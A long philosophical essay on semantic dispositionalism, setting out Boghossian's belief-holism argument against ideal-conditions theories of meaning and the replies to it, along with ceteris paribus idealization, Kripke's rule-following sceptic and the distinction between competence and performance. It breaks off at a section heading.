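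A dispositionalist who treats the identity of meaning and dispositions as an empirical discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, must still avoid semantic terms. The claim about water is informative because chemists can describe a molecule of H2O without mentioning water. The dispositionalist likewise has to specify the ideal conditions, O, without mentioning meaning. Boghossian's main argument is that this can't be done, because what a person judges on seeing something depends on what else she believes.

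## Boghossian's argument from the way beliefs depend on one another

Suppose Neil is in Australia and sees a currawong, a large black bird with white markings that people easily confuse with the Australian magpie. The light is good and he is wide awake, but he thinks, "Lo, a magpie." Boghossian suggests that Neil may make this mistake because he believes that magpies look like this, that magpies are the only birds in the area, or that whatever the Pope says is true and the Pope has said that this bird is a magpie.

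Daylight, sobriety and sleep don't prevent mistakes like these, because they don't correct false beliefs about birds. Neil can mistake a currawong for a magpie without even seeing it. Boghossian adds in *Naturalizing Content* that Neil may hear a currawong call and believe that magpies sound like that.

*Belief holism* is the fact that what a person comes to believe when she perceives something depends on what else she believes. Boghossian holds that almost any stimulus can cause almost any belief, given suitable background beliefs. The smell of coffee could make Neil think a magpie was nearby if he believed that magpies gather wherever people drink coffee.

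Boghossian's argument from belief holism runs as follows:

1. A dispositional theory needs ideal conditions, O, in which Neil thinks "magpie" only of magpies, and it must describe O without semantic or intentional terms.
2. With suitable background beliefs, Neil could think "magpie" in response to almost anything.
3. So O must exclude every set of background beliefs that would lead him from something other than a magpie to the thought of a magpie.
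4. There is no end to these sets of beliefs.
5. To guarantee in non-semantic terms that Neil has none of them, we must be able to say in such terms what it is to have a belief with a given content.
6. But that is what we wanted the dispositional theory to tell us. If we could already say it, we would not need the theory.

He concludes that if any reductive account of meaning is possible, it will not be a dispositional one.

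The second step is stronger than the argument requires. Perhaps some stimuli could never make Neil think of magpies, whatever else he believed. The argument requires only that O fail to exclude one set of misleading beliefs, since the theory would then count currawongs, or whatever else misled him, as part of what his symbol means.

A dispositionalist might try to avoid the problem by appealing to how things appear to Neil rather than to what he believes. Appearances depend less on background beliefs. The two lines in a familiar optical illusion still look unequal to people who know they are equal. But a currawong can look like a magpie even to someone who knows it isn't one. If Neil's symbol stood for whatever looks a certain way to him, it would mean *magpie-looking thing*, and its extension would again include currawongs.

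Jerry Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence does not rely on ideal conditions, but Boghossian argues that it faces the same difficulty. Fodor had appealed to belief holism to explain why "cow" stands for cows and not for the glimpses and sounds through which people detect them. Given the right background beliefs, he argued, almost any glimpse could make someone think of a cow, so there is no definite set of glimpses for the word to stand for. Boghossian points out that, by the same reasoning, almost anything that isn't a cow could make someone think of one.

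### A mistake that no belief explains

Removing every misleading belief might still not be enough. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that differs chemically from water but behaves just like it except in gravitational fields as intense as those inside black holes, where no human being could survive. He supposes that our lakes and rivers contain small amounts of ABC. In any conditions we could reach, whatever disposes us to call H2O "water" also disposes us to call ABC "water". Yet Boghossian thinks ABC would be an impurity in the water, as iron pyrites is in a sample of gold, and not water itself.

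This argument depends on a judgement about an unusual case, though not on belief holism. A dispositionalist could accept that "water" would apply to ABC, on the grounds that nobody could ever discover otherwise. It is much harder to accept that "horse" applies to cows, because the walker who approaches the cow can find out that she was wrong. Neil could likewise learn to tell a currawong from a magpie, so the dispositionalist can't dismiss his mistake in the same way.

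### Three objections in one argument

In *Does 'Belief-Holism' Show that Reductive Dispositionalism About Content Could Not Be True?*, his contribution to a 2003 symposium with Weir, Alexander Miller separates three objections in Boghossian's argument. He calls them the circularity, open-endedness and certification objections, and he argues that all three fail.

In Boghossian's papers, the circularity objection is that we can exclude the misleading beliefs only by mentioning their contents. The open-endedness objection is that there are too many of these beliefs for anyone to exclude them all. The certification objection is that even if somebody stated the right conditions, nobody could establish that they were right.

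Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, doubts that the first two objections are independent. A dispositionalist could avoid an endless list by saying that Neil must have "no beliefs that would mislead him about magpies". This condition is short, but it mentions beliefs and what they are about, so it avoids the open-endedness objection only by making the account circular.

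### Excluding a belief without saying what it is

In his 1989 paper, Boghossian says that to exclude the misleading beliefs we would need necessary and sufficient conditions, in non-semantic terms, for having a belief with a certain content. But a necessary condition would be enough. Suppose nobody can have beliefs about the Pope without some contact, however indirect, with people who talk about him. We could then make sure that Neil didn't trust the Pope about birds by raising him on an island that no such people, or their books, had ever reached.

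To rule out a belief, then, we need only make sure that something necessary for it is missing. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian asks only for naturalistic *necessary* conditions for the beliefs in question.

But O must also leave Neil able to recognize magpies, which requires some idea of what they look like. Suppose he believes, truly, that magpies are large black and white birds. This belief helps him recognize magpies, but it also leads him to mistake a currawong for a magpie. If O excludes the belief, he will stop misidentifying currawongs, but he may also stop recognizing magpies. The island upbringing removes his trust in the Pope without affecting his ability to recognize birds. It would be much harder to find a condition that prevented all his mistakes about magpies and left his knowledge of them intact.

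### Defining all the beliefs together

A more systematic way to avoid the circle goes back to Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis applied it to the mind. Lewis proposed defining all our terms for mental states at once, by the causes and effects we ordinarily take these states to have. Each definition may mention the other states, because we can replace all their names with variables.

An example from algebra shows why this need not be circular. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, each equation describes x in terms of y, but we can solve them together to find that x is 7 and y is 3 without knowing either number beforehand.

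We can do the same with two of Neil's beliefs. Let MAG be the belief that there is a magpie here, and let LOOK be the belief that magpies look like currawongs. A miniature theory of Neil, T(MAG, LOOK), might consist of four claims:

- If light from a magpie reaches Neil's eyes, he goes into MAG.
- If light from a currawong reaches his eyes, he goes into MAG if he is in LOOK, and otherwise does not.
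- If he spends an afternoon with a book in which the letters "magpie" are printed under pictures of currawongs, he goes into LOOK.
- If he is in MAG and hears the sounds "What's that?", he produces the sound "magpie".

Now replace the names of the beliefs with variables:

There is exactly one pair of states, x and y, such that T(x, y).

MAG is then the state x, and LOOK is the state y. The theory mentions birds, light, ink and sounds, but not what Neil believes or means. We can therefore include "Neil is not in y" among the ideal conditions. This excludes his false belief about magpies by identifying it through its causes and effects, without mentioning its content.

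So circularity can be avoided, as long as the definitions pick out the right states. The four claims above are far too few to do so, because they would be just as true if x were the belief that there is a magpie *or a robot magpie* here. Lewis's method uses everything that people commonly take for granted about the mind, in the hope that only one set of states will fit all of it.

It also leaves open a question that Berg and Guardo raised about sober and drunken speakers. Neil goes into x when he sees a magpie, and also when he sees a currawong while in y. We can use the definitions to identify y, but they give no reason why the cases without y should determine what x is about. If we answer that y is the state in which Neil goes wrong, we have already assumed that x is about magpies.

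### Miller's earlier case against the method

Miller himself rejected this version of dispositionalism in 1997. He accepted that it escapes the circularity objection but argued, as Podlaskowski reports, that the problem of infinity comes back when we try to list the commonplaces about the mind that the definitions require.

The miniature theory already has this problem. According to its second claim, a currawong won't make Neil think of a magpie unless he is in LOOK. That is false, because he may have a good idea of what magpies look like and still defer to the Pope. To correct the claim, we would have to say "if he is in LOOK, or in POPE, or in ONLY-MAGPIES, or …", and each new state would need a variable and further claims to define it. Since endlessly many beliefs could mislead him, we could never finish writing the theory.

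This is a problem if we must list the beliefs one by one, but a short description can cover infinitely many cases. The rule for adding in columns, for example, takes a few lines to state but applies to every pair of numbers. A theory might similarly state general principles about belief, such as that people who believe one thing, and believe that a second follows from it, tend to believe the second too. This principle covers Neil's deference to the Pope and countless other ways a currawong can lead to the thought of a magpie. We could then use Lewis's method to define the relation of believing by its place in these principles, instead of defining beliefs one at a time.

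If that worked, we could try to exclude all the misleading beliefs by requiring that Neil have no false background beliefs. This one condition would exclude his mistaken beliefs about the Pope, which birds live nearby and what magpies look like.

True beliefs can mislead him too. Suppose that ninety-nine out of every hundred black and white birds in the area are magpies, and Neil knows this. When a currawong flies past, he reasonably concludes that it is a magpie, even though none of his background beliefs is false. We could also require him to know all the relevant facts about the bird, but one of these is that it is a currawong, so we would just be requiring him to be right. We could instead forbid him to rely on what is usual, but then he could hardly identify anything, since people nearly always recognize birds by signs that have exceptions.

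General conditions can replace the list, so its length isn't the real obstacle. But the general conditions that come to mind either allow some mistakes or exclude them by requiring that Neil be right. This doesn't prove that a better condition is impossible, so the open-endedness objection shows less than Boghossian wanted.

### Other things being equal

Denis McManus had already replied to the problem of infinity in 2000. Podlaskowski reports that, for McManus, the problem depends only on a feature of every ceteris paribus clause, the qualification "other things being equal" that we attach to generalizations with exceptions. A glass will break if a rock hits it, other things being equal. It may not break if somebody has wrapped it in a blanket, if the rock is made of foam, or if a bystander sticks out a hand in time. Nobody could complete this list, but we still call the glass fragile. McManus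 concludes that any difficulty here concerns our understanding of dispositions in general and has no special connection with the mind.

The comparison shows that a disposition can exist even if no one can list everything that would interfere with it. But a rough generalization is enough to explain why a glass broke, whereas a dispositional theory of meaning has to determine an extension, so it must be right about every case. If we overlook blankets, our generalization about glass has one more exception and the glass is no less fragile, but if the dispositionalist overlooks the Pope, his theory implies that Neil's symbol applies to currawongs.

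Podlaskowski disagrees with McManus for another reason. He thinks the problem of infinity arises from the way beliefs depend on one another, and that an account of this dependence can solve it.

One might also ask why anybody has to state the conditions. Perhaps O exists, and Neil's dispositions in O fix what he means, but a description of O would be too long for a person to write down. Boghossian replies that a naturalistic theory of meaning is supposed to remove a mystery. Reductionists usually hold that meaning *supervenes* on physical facts, so that no two things could differ in meaning without some physical difference. He finds it mysterious how such different properties could be necessarily connected, and a theory that nobody can state would leave this unexplained.

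This objection concerns what we can understand, and the physical facts might determine meaning whether or not we understand how. But Kripke's sceptic asked *which* fact makes Jones an adder, and citing her dispositions in conditions that nobody can describe does little to answer that.

### Could anyone tell that the conditions were ideal?

For the certification objection, Boghossian supposes that someone has in fact stumbled on the right conditions and described them naturalistically. Call the proposed conditions C. To show that C is ideal for "magpie", she would have to show that if C holds, then the following is true of Neil:

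not B1, and not B2, and not B3, and so on

Each B is a set of beliefs that could lead Neil to take something else for a magpie. To tell that C excludes a given B, we need to know a naturalistic condition that is necessary for having those beliefs, so that we can check that it is absent in C. But many dispositional theories claim to offer only *sufficient* conditions for meaning something. From such a theory we may be able to conclude that Neil has a certain belief if he satisfies the conditions, but not that he lacks it if he doesn't.

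A stronger theory would state necessary and sufficient conditions. Boghossian replies that we still could not use it to certify C, because the series has no end and any belief might appear in it. He concludes that trying to construct such theories is pointless, since we could never convince ourselves that we had succeeded.

Nobody could check the series item by item, but a general reason can settle all the cases together. We know that 2 is the only even prime, for example, because every larger even number is divisible by 2. A general theory of what it takes to have a belief might give us a similar reason to think that C excluded every B. We could also test a theory on cases in which nobody doubts what a speaker means. If it assigned the right meanings to thousands of words, including words its inventor had not considered, that would be a reason to believe it, as it would be for any other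 scientific theory.

Boghossian might say that this evidence begs the question, but relying on known meanings is no more circular here than it was for the psychologists who scored people's use of common words. The certification objection is also the least damaging of the three, because even if it succeeded, a dispositional theory could still be true without anyone being able to know that it was.

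### Networks of dispositions

Podlaskowski thinks Boghossian's argument works only against theories that tie each symbol directly to things in the world. On such a theory, Neil's thoughts are about magpies because he has a single disposition to apply a symbol to magpies in appropriate conditions. Podlaskowski prefers a conceptual-role theory, on which the content of a thought depends on many dispositions together. Some of these connect symbols with things, and others connect symbols with one another, such as a disposition to infer one sentence from two others.

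In Podlaskowski's example, a thinker is disposed to accept "If there are magpie droppings, there are magpies about". She finds some droppings and comes to think that there are magpies about, without having seen one. He explains that her dispositions are connected because they involve the same symbols, so one can trigger another. A longer chain of dispositions would explain a less direct route to a belief in the same way. He argues that this explanation accounts for how beliefs influence one another without assuming anything about content, since it mentions only symbols and dispositions. He thinks that it answers the circularity objection, and that the infinity objection then loses its force too.

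This shows how a reductionist could describe belief holism. But Boghossian's complaint was that the dispositionalist has to identify which influences of beliefs on one another lead to mistakes. He did not say that these influences were impossible to describe.

Suppose that Neil's network includes these two links:

- He is disposed to go from "It is a black and white bird that warbles" to "It is a magpie".
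- He is disposed to go from "The Pope says it is a magpie" to "It is a magpie".

Both are dispositions to move from one symbol to another, and the second may be the stronger. But we want to say that the first has something to do with what he means by "magpie" and that the second is just a credulous habit.

If both links help to fix the content of the symbol, then Neil will mean something different by "magpie" when he loses his faith in the Pope. Meaning and belief would no longer be separate. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* draws this consequence for any theory that equates a term's meaning with the total set of inferences in which it occurs. Every change in those inferences would change the term's meaning, and it seems that two people could never disagree.

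If only the first link counts, we need a principle that distinguishes it from the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, drawing this line seems to require a version of the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of their meaning, and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. Many philosophers have distrusted that distinction since W. V. Quine attacked it in 1951, though some have tried to defend it or to do without it. We would also have to draw the line reductively, so we could not say that the first link counts because it belongs to the meaning of "magpie".

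Podlaskowski instead keeps the appropriate conditions and says that only the dispositions that manifest in those conditions fix content. He acknowledges that without the conditions there would be no way to settle which dispositions count and no basis for saying that anyone had made an error. He also grants that a description of the conditions should mention the absence of interference from other dispositions, but he thinks this is harmless because he has already explained the relations between contents in non-intentional terms.

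But it is a problem if the explanation depends on the appropriate conditions. Neil's disposition to believe the Pope can interfere with his disposition to recognize magpies, but the reverse can also happen if he looks at the currawong more closely and begins to have doubts. To say which disposition is interfering, Podlaskowski needs to know which one fixes the content of "magpie", and the appropriate conditions were supposed to determine that.

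Podlaskowski may have underestimated this problem because he treats belief holism as an instance of *semantic* holism, the view that the content of a mental state depends on its relations to other contents. Boghossian's argument relies only on belief holism. Neil's trust in the Pope can affect whether he thinks he is looking at a magpie even if it doesn't affect what that thought is about. A theory of how contents depend on one another therefore doesn't identify which beliefs caused his error.

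### One proposal at a time

By 2003 Miller no longer thought that Boghossian had found a general obstacle. In his symposium paper with Weir, he concludes that, for all Boghossian has shown, we must assess theories that rely on ideal conditions case by case. The replies above partly support him. Lewis's method lets us refer to a belief without mentioning its content, and general principles can replace an endless list.

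But the case of the currawong is still a good test of any particular proposal. Neil is sober and well rested, he sees the bird clearly, and he calls it a magpie because he trusts the Pope. A dispositionalist has to explain why the proposed conditions exclude this response, without appealing to the fact that Neil is wrong. The conditions also have to leave in place the beliefs Neil uses to recognize real magpies.

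## Whether "other things being equal" can carry the idealization

A dispositionalist who cannot list everything that might cause Jones to make a mistake could simply say that Jones is disposed to answer with the sum *other things being equal*. Economists similarly hold that when demand rises and supply stays constant, the price will rise unless something interferes. Earman and Roberts (1999) doubt that a finite description could cover everything that might interfere, and call such a clause "irredeemably vague", but economists still use it. McManus made a similar point about fragile glass.

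*Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski and Jones, 2012) distinguishes two uses of "other things being equal" in a theory of meaning. The first is to place a speaker in favourable circumstances, where nothing interferes with her answers. The second is to change the speaker herself, by giving her enough memory and a long enough life to deal with numbers she could never take in as she is.

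### Kripke's dilemma

Kripke suggests that "other things being equal" might mean that Jones would give the sum if somebody stuffed her brain with enough extra matter and prolonged her life. He objects that nobody knows what would happen then, and that such speculation "should be left to science fiction writers and futurologists". For all we know, she would go mad or start to quadd.

The dispositionalist could try to exclude these outcomes by adding that the enlarged Jones must still answer according to the function she actually meant. Kripke replies that this is circular, because her idealized dispositions then pick out addition only if it is already settled that she meant addition.

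Alternatively, the dispositionalist could leave the clause open and say that Jones will give the sum unless something interferes, where "interference" means whatever stops her from giving it. No answer of hers could then count against this claim, but the same would be true of the sceptic's rival claim that Jones will give the quum unless something interferes. He will say that something interfered when she answered 125.

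Philosophers of science know this problem from other fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, many of them have argued that laws qualified by "other things being equal" have no testable content.

### Ideal gases and fast tortoises

Jerry Fodor thought that Kripke was asking for knowledge nobody needs. Physicists accept the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law is exact only for a gas whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Kowalenko (2008), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, explains that such a gas would require a world without electrical forces, and that we are nowhere near understanding such a world. Fodor concludes that we can likewise accept that Jones would compute the sum of any two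 numbers if her memory were unbounded, without knowing what else would be true of her.

Boghossian agrees and applies the point to horses on Alpha Centauri. A speaker would probably die on the way there, but we can still claim to know that if she survived the trip, she would call those horses "horse".

This answers the complaint about science fiction, but the complaint about circularity is harder to answer. Physicists can say what makes a gas ideal by describing its molecules, without adding that its pressure and volume must vary as the law predicts. "Unbounded memory" may also avoid circularity as a way of handling large numbers, but it doesn't correct the error of Smith, the adder who never carries. With unlimited memory and time, she could add numbers a million digits long, but she still wouldn't carry.

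We can't credit a thing with a disposition just because it would act in a certain way if conditions were ideal. Boghossian's example is a tortoise that would overtake a hare under ideal conditions, which include the tortoise being much bigger and faster. Only some idealizations are permissible, and he admits that nobody has a systematic account of which. Kowalenko (2003) says more generally, in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, that any claim about a thing's dispositions is true under the right ideal conditions.

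Smith would answer 38 to 19 + 19 under ideal conditions, if those include having learned to carry. This idealization removes an obstacle if she means addition, as ignoring friction does in physics, but if she means carryless addition, it turns her into someone else, like the tortoise with longer legs. So we can't tell whether the idealization is permissible until we know what she means.

One could try to draw the line by a thing's present properties. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, starts from David Lewis's analysis, on which a thing has a disposition only because of an intrinsic property it already has, meaning one that doesn't depend on anything outside it. The fast tortoise wins because of properties that the ordinary tortoise lacks. Guardo develops Boghossian's example into an argument that the dispositions the ideal-conditions theory needs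 do not exist. Jones might still pass Lewis's test if her brain already contains a method that would work for longer numbers given more room. Smith's brain contains no method of carrying, so the test doesn't support the claim that she is really disposed to say 38.

Boghossian holds that Kripke has the burden of proving that we may not idealize Jones's memory. That is reasonable if the question is whether Kripke has refuted dispositionalism, but less so if the dispositionalist is supposed to tell the sceptic which fact makes Jones an adder. The dispositionalist would then have to explain which idealizations reveal that fact.

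Podlaskowski and Jones add that even if we know which trait to idealize, we can idealize it in many ways. A speaker with unlimited memory could have a brain made of carbon or one made of silicon, and perhaps she would add with the first but quadd with the second. They recommend *abstracting* instead, which means leaving the trait out of the model. An astronomer who calculates a planet's orbit usually does not assign the planet any temperature. Since there is only one way to leave temperature out, she does not have to choose among the many false temperatures she could assign.

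This makes the choice of a model less arbitrary, but we still have to decide which traits to leave out. Podlaskowski and Jones expect scientists to identify the traits that are irrelevant to a speaker's competence with "+", and they see no reason why this research must presuppose facts about meaning. Limited memory is plausibly one such trait. It is much less clear how scientists would classify Smith's habit of not carrying, because the habit is irrelevant to her competence if she means addition but part of it if she means carryless addition.

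### Exceptions with causes of their own

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey offered a way out of the dilemma. They proposed that in a law of the form "other things being equal, if A happens then B happens", the clause is not empty if, whenever A happens without B, some factor explains the exception and also explains something else. An astrologer might say that people born in March become rich, other things being equal, and blame a bad aura whenever one of them stays poor. If the aura explains nothing else, he has only named the exception, and his claim does not meet their condition.

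Jones slipped and answered 115 that Friday because she was tired, and her tiredness also explains why she yawned and missed her bus stop. The exception therefore has an independent explanation. That explanation doesn't mention what Jones means, so the "other things being equal" clause isn't circular. The clause isn't empty either, because a series of unexplained wrong answers would count against the generalization.

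Smith's case is less straightforward. If we explain her answer of 28 by her habit of not carrying, the habit may explain only more answers of the same kind. But suppose she had chickenpox the week her class learned to carry. The illness then explains both her mistakes and the scar on her chin, so "other things being equal, Smith gives the sum" meets the condition. But "other things being equal, Smith gives the carryless sum" also meets it, since it has hardly any exceptions to explain. Pietroski and Rey wanted to show that a hedged law can have content, but two incompatible accounts of what Smith means can both have content.

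### Can the sceptic call 125 the exception?

The sceptic can apply the same condition to Jones. He claims that, other things being equal, she answers with the quum, and that her answer of 125 to 68 + 57 is an exception. He explains the exception by the state of her brain as she worked through the columns. This state also explains the small 1 she pencilled above the tens column, so it has an effect besides her answer.

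The condition is so weak that claims much less plausible than this one also meet it. Suppose that every answer anyone gives has a cause that we could identify by its other effects. Then "other things being equal, people in hats answer every sum with 5" meets the condition, because whatever leads a person in a hat to give a different answer will have other effects too.

We therefore need a stricter idea of interference. According to *Other Things Being Equal*, a defence of such laws, real interfering factors must explain the apparent exceptions, and these must be factors that we idealize away from when we state the law. Jones's column method does not seem to interfere with anything, since she used the same method to get 46 from 12 + 34, where the sceptic agrees that nothing went wrong.

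A sceptic can avoid this reply by choosing a different function. Kowalenko describes a model on which adults retrieve the answers to simple sums from long-term memory, although later evidence suggests that they sometimes calculate them. Suppose Jones knows the sums of single digits by heart and works out all other sums in columns. The sceptic can then invent a function that agrees with addition for single digits and otherwise gives 5. He can describe the column method as a separate process that interferes only when the numbers are longer.

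But we can ask what Jones would do without the supposed interference. When she is no longer tired, she goes back to answering 125. If she lost the column method, she would not start answering 5, but would probably say that she didn't know. She has no tendency to answer 5 for the column method to suppress. This gives the dispositionalist a good answer, in purely causal terms, to the sceptic's quus generalization.

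The same test counts against him in Smith's case. When we remove tiredness, drink and distraction, she still says 28. She might have said 38 if she had never had chickenpox, but only because she would have learned a method that she now lacks, just as a tortoise might have been fast if it had had different ancestors. So a notion of interference strict enough to defeat the sceptic implies that Smith means carryless addition.

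### Does science idealize in this way?

Martin Kusch defended Kripke in 2005 by arguing that the dispositionalist's idealizations are unlike those of science. Kowalenko, who disagrees, reports that Kusch found three features in the ideal gas law that Fodor's law about unbounded memory lacks. The gas law belongs to an established body of theory. Experimenters can get real gases to come close to the values that it predicts. And physicists can make its predictions more accurate by removing some of the idealization, as in van der Waals' equation:

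(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a corrects for the attraction between molecules, and b for the room they take up. If both are zero, we get the ideal gas law back. Kusch sees no comparable correction for a law about adding numbers far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

Kowalenko answers that the first requirement would have excluded many laws when they were new. He also denies that an idealization has to approximate what we observe, using an example from Ronald Laymon. A hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine are equal in strength and alternate in direction, while the last is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers them one at a time will calculate a net force of f, then 0, then f again. Her model becomes more realistic at every step, but its predictions do not steadily improve, and she reaches the right answer only when she includes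 the last force. Kowalenko concludes that some idealizations serve to isolate one component of a complicated process and may predict the overall behaviour of that process badly.

The example shows that Kusch was wrong to expect steady improvement. It doesn't show that an idealization needs no connection with what happens, since Laymon's scientist can predict the particle's acceleration once she knows all the forces. Someone who idealizes Jones's memory should similarly be able to say how its actual limits contribute to her mistakes.

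Kusch also considered whether a ceteris paribus law might describe a single disposition that rarely acts alone. He accepted this for some psychological laws, such as the one about the illusion in which equal lines look unequal. But he doubted that Jones's disposition to add would survive in a brain the size of a universe.

Kowalenko answers him with research on mental arithmetic. Psychologists distinguish working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, from the systems that process numbers. One study found that older subjects answered faster than younger ones but not more accurately, which he takes as evidence that working memory can improve without a change in arithmetical understanding. He also combines error rates from two other studies, in which adults got about 1% of single-digit additions wrong, 18% of problems that mixed addition and subtraction of three small numbers,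 and 28% of such problems with two-digit numbers. If the trend continues, the error rate will approach 100%.

One could explain this by saying that people compute some function that departs from addition as the numbers grow. Kowalenko thinks it is simpler to suppose that they add but run out of memory. He compares working memory to a speed limiter on a car, which hides how fast the engine can go.

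He has only three figures, and they come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence for a curve. The separation of memory from arithmetic is better evidence, and it makes idealizing Jones's memory seem reasonable. But an error rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to memory, as Smith's does when it approaches 100% with longer numbers.

We could tell her apart from a forgetful adder by which sums she gets wrong, but carryless addition would predict those errors perfectly. Simplicity doesn't favour addition either, because her procedure has one step fewer than ours. Kowalenko points out that psychologists who study patterns of error have found no reason to doubt that their subjects are trying to add. He also says these psychologists assume that the subjects have understood the question. That assumption is sensible in a laboratory, but a reductive theory can't rely on what people understand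 or try to do.

In his earlier work on Kripke, Kowalenko was less hopeful about help from science. He argued that choosing a disposition to explain someone's behaviour is like choosing a curve to fit a set of points, and that we need a method for deciding which idealizations are legitimate. He did not expect natural science to provide much of that method, because scientists themselves rely on idealization everywhere.

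Cheng (2009), in *Semantic Dispositionalism, Idealization, and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, also takes Kusch's proposed differences one at a time and finds that dispositionalists and scientists are more alike than not in each respect. He notes that most of Kripke's opponents think his argument proves too much, because it would count against respectable science as well as dispositionalism. This is a strong reply to Kusch's attempt to separate the two, but it does not solve Smith's case. A physicist can work out how the attraction between molecules affects a gas without assuming that there is a function the gas should follow, but it is hard to see how we could classify Smith's habit as interference without first deciding which function she means.

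### Doing without the clause

Båve hopes to avoid the whole dispute. He thinks a dispositionalist who tries to exclude every possible exception faces a dilemma. A list of exceptions would be intolerably long and perhaps infinite, while a ceteris paribus clause risks making the theory false or trivial. As with addition, he instead relies on undemanding dispositions, which have few exceptions.

Simplified a little, his first definition of the concept *and* says that a thinker possesses it just in case she has some concept, c, such that the following holds for any propositions p and q:

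- If she considered inferring p, or q, from "p c q" for an appropriate amount of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.
- If she considered inferring "p c q" from p and q for an appropriate amount of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.

"Immediately" here means without relying on any other beliefs. Considering an inference is something close to entertaining its premises and conclusion, which Båve thinks small children can do. A *motivating* reason is whatever leads a person to act as she does, and it may be a bad one. A logician with an eccentric theory might refuse to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". She can still have the concept *and*, because her theory gives her a motivating reason to refuse.

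The definition isn't trivial, because *or* does not meet its first condition. Someone with that concept could consider inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining or it is snowing", have no motivating reason against it, and still not make the inference.

Båve says that the requirement to consider an inference also handles propositions too long to entertain. If a thinker cannot consider them, her failure to infer anything from them does not count as an exception. But he grants that she would have to make the inference in the closest possible world in which she did consider them. That is again a claim about someone with an enlarged mind, so he still seems to need Fodor's reply.

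To allow for neural noise, he requires the two conditionals to hold only sufficiently often over a long enough period. He thinks that requiring the absence of neural malfunction instead would make the theory trivial, because we would have to define malfunction as a failure to make these very inferences. "Sufficiently often" is vague, but he argues that the line between having a concept and lacking it is vague too.

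Båve concludes that someone lacks the concept if she regularly considers these simple inferences, has no reason against them and still doesn't make them. He therefore rules out Smith's kind of mistake in the basic inferences, though people who have the concept may still reason badly with it elsewhere. This is plausible for *and*, since it is hard to imagine what such a mistake would be like.

The two preconditions, that the thinker is considering the inference and has no motivating reason against it, are more definite than "other things being equal", but both seem to involve content. Considering an inference means entertaining particular propositions, and having a motivating reason against it means having a belief that, together with other beliefs and desires, motivates one not to make it. Båve replies that his definition would be circular only if "and", or a synonym, appeared on its right-hand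 side as the name of the concept. He admits that the right-hand side presupposes that the thinker has the concept, but considers this harmless.

Taking for granted the propositions a thinker considers is harmless if we want to know what distinguishes *and* from her other concepts. But Kripke's sceptic wants to know what gives her thoughts any content at all, and an answer to him can't begin with those propositions. Båve suggests that we may be able to describe inference without intentional terms, as a process in which some beliefs cause others in a certain way. We would then also need a non-intentional account of belief and of what makes one belief a reason against an inference. Lewis's method of defining mental states together might provide such an account, but it would have to identify the state of considering "p and q" before we could use Båve's conditionals to say what "and" means.

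## Competence and performance

Linguists also have to set speakers' mistakes aside, and they do so by describing what a speaker knows instead of the circumstances she is in. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from *performance*, her use of it on particular occasions. A theory of competence describes an ideal speaker who is unaffected by limited memory, distraction or lapses of attention.

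Most people can't follow the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died." But English allows us to add "that the cat bit" to "the mouse", and "that the dog chased" to "the cat", and the sentence results from doing both. On Chomsky's view, the speaker's internal grammar permits the sentence, but she can't keep track of it in memory.

A dispositionalist can treat Jones in the same way. Her brain contains a system that computes addition, and when she is tired, other processes distort its output. What she means by "+" depends on the dispositions this system alone produces. This looks like an improvement on appealing to ideal conditions, because the dispositionalist no longer has to find circumstances in which Jones never makes a mistake. Because the system already exists, he also doesn't have to guess what she would say if her brain were much larger.

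### What "competence" takes for granted

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke finds the usual arguments for Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance persuasive, and objects only to using it to answer the sceptic.

He considers two things we might mean by saying that giving the sum is part of Jones's competence. We might mean that the sum is the answer that accords with the rule she intended. But the sceptic has asked what makes it true that she intended that rule. Or we might mean that she would give the sum if we removed all her dispositions to make mistakes. But a disposition to make a mistake is a disposition to give an answer that doesn't accord with the function she meant, so we must know which function she meant before we can tell which dispositions to remove.

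Kripke gives the name "skaddition" to the function that fits all of a speaker's answers, mistakes included. For Smith, this is carryless addition. We should ignore her disposition to answer 19 + 19 with 28 if she means addition, but not if she means skaddition. Kripke concludes that we can't use the notion of competence to decide which she means, because we have to decide that before we know what her competence is.

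This rules out defining competence as whatever remains when we take the mistakes away. Chomsky, however, thinks competence is a real state of the mind or brain that scientists could discover.

### Melted wires

The sceptic could reinterpret any rule that Jones cited, but a mechanism seems immune to this. An adding machine doesn't interpret its wiring, and if Jones's brain contains such a machine, perhaps she means whatever function it computes. Kripke argues against this proposal too.

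Kripke asks what "the machine" refers to. If it is a program written on paper, it needs interpreting. If it is a physical object, it can handle only finitely many numbers, and indefinitely many programs agree with everything it can do. A physical machine can also break down. When its wires melt or its gears slip, it may give answers that we don't count as values of the function it computes. We decide what counts as a breakdown by looking to the program the designer had in mind, so melting wires would not be a breakdown if the designer had relied on them to melt.

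Suppose an electric adding machine uses a wire to carry digits, and the wire melts on a hot afternoon. From then on the machine answers 19 + 19 with 28. If an accountant had it built, it is broken. But a cipher office whose clerks add without carrying might have bought an ordinary machine and fitted a wire that would melt and disconnect the carrying mechanism. Once the wire melts, their machine works as planned. The two machines could be physically identical, so we couldn't tell which of them is broken by examining them.

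If Kripke is right, the physical machine does no work in answering the sceptic. Once we know the designer's program, we know which function is in question without looking at the machine, and until we know it we can't tell the machine's proper output from its errors. Jones's brain is in a worse position, because nobody designed it. (Some philosophers assign the designer's part to natural selection.)

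An engineer who found the accountant's machine in a field might still think he could tell that something had gone wrong. He could see the melted metal, work out that the machine used to carry digits, and conclude that it was supposed to, but that conclusion would be an inference about what its maker intended.

### Chomsky's answer

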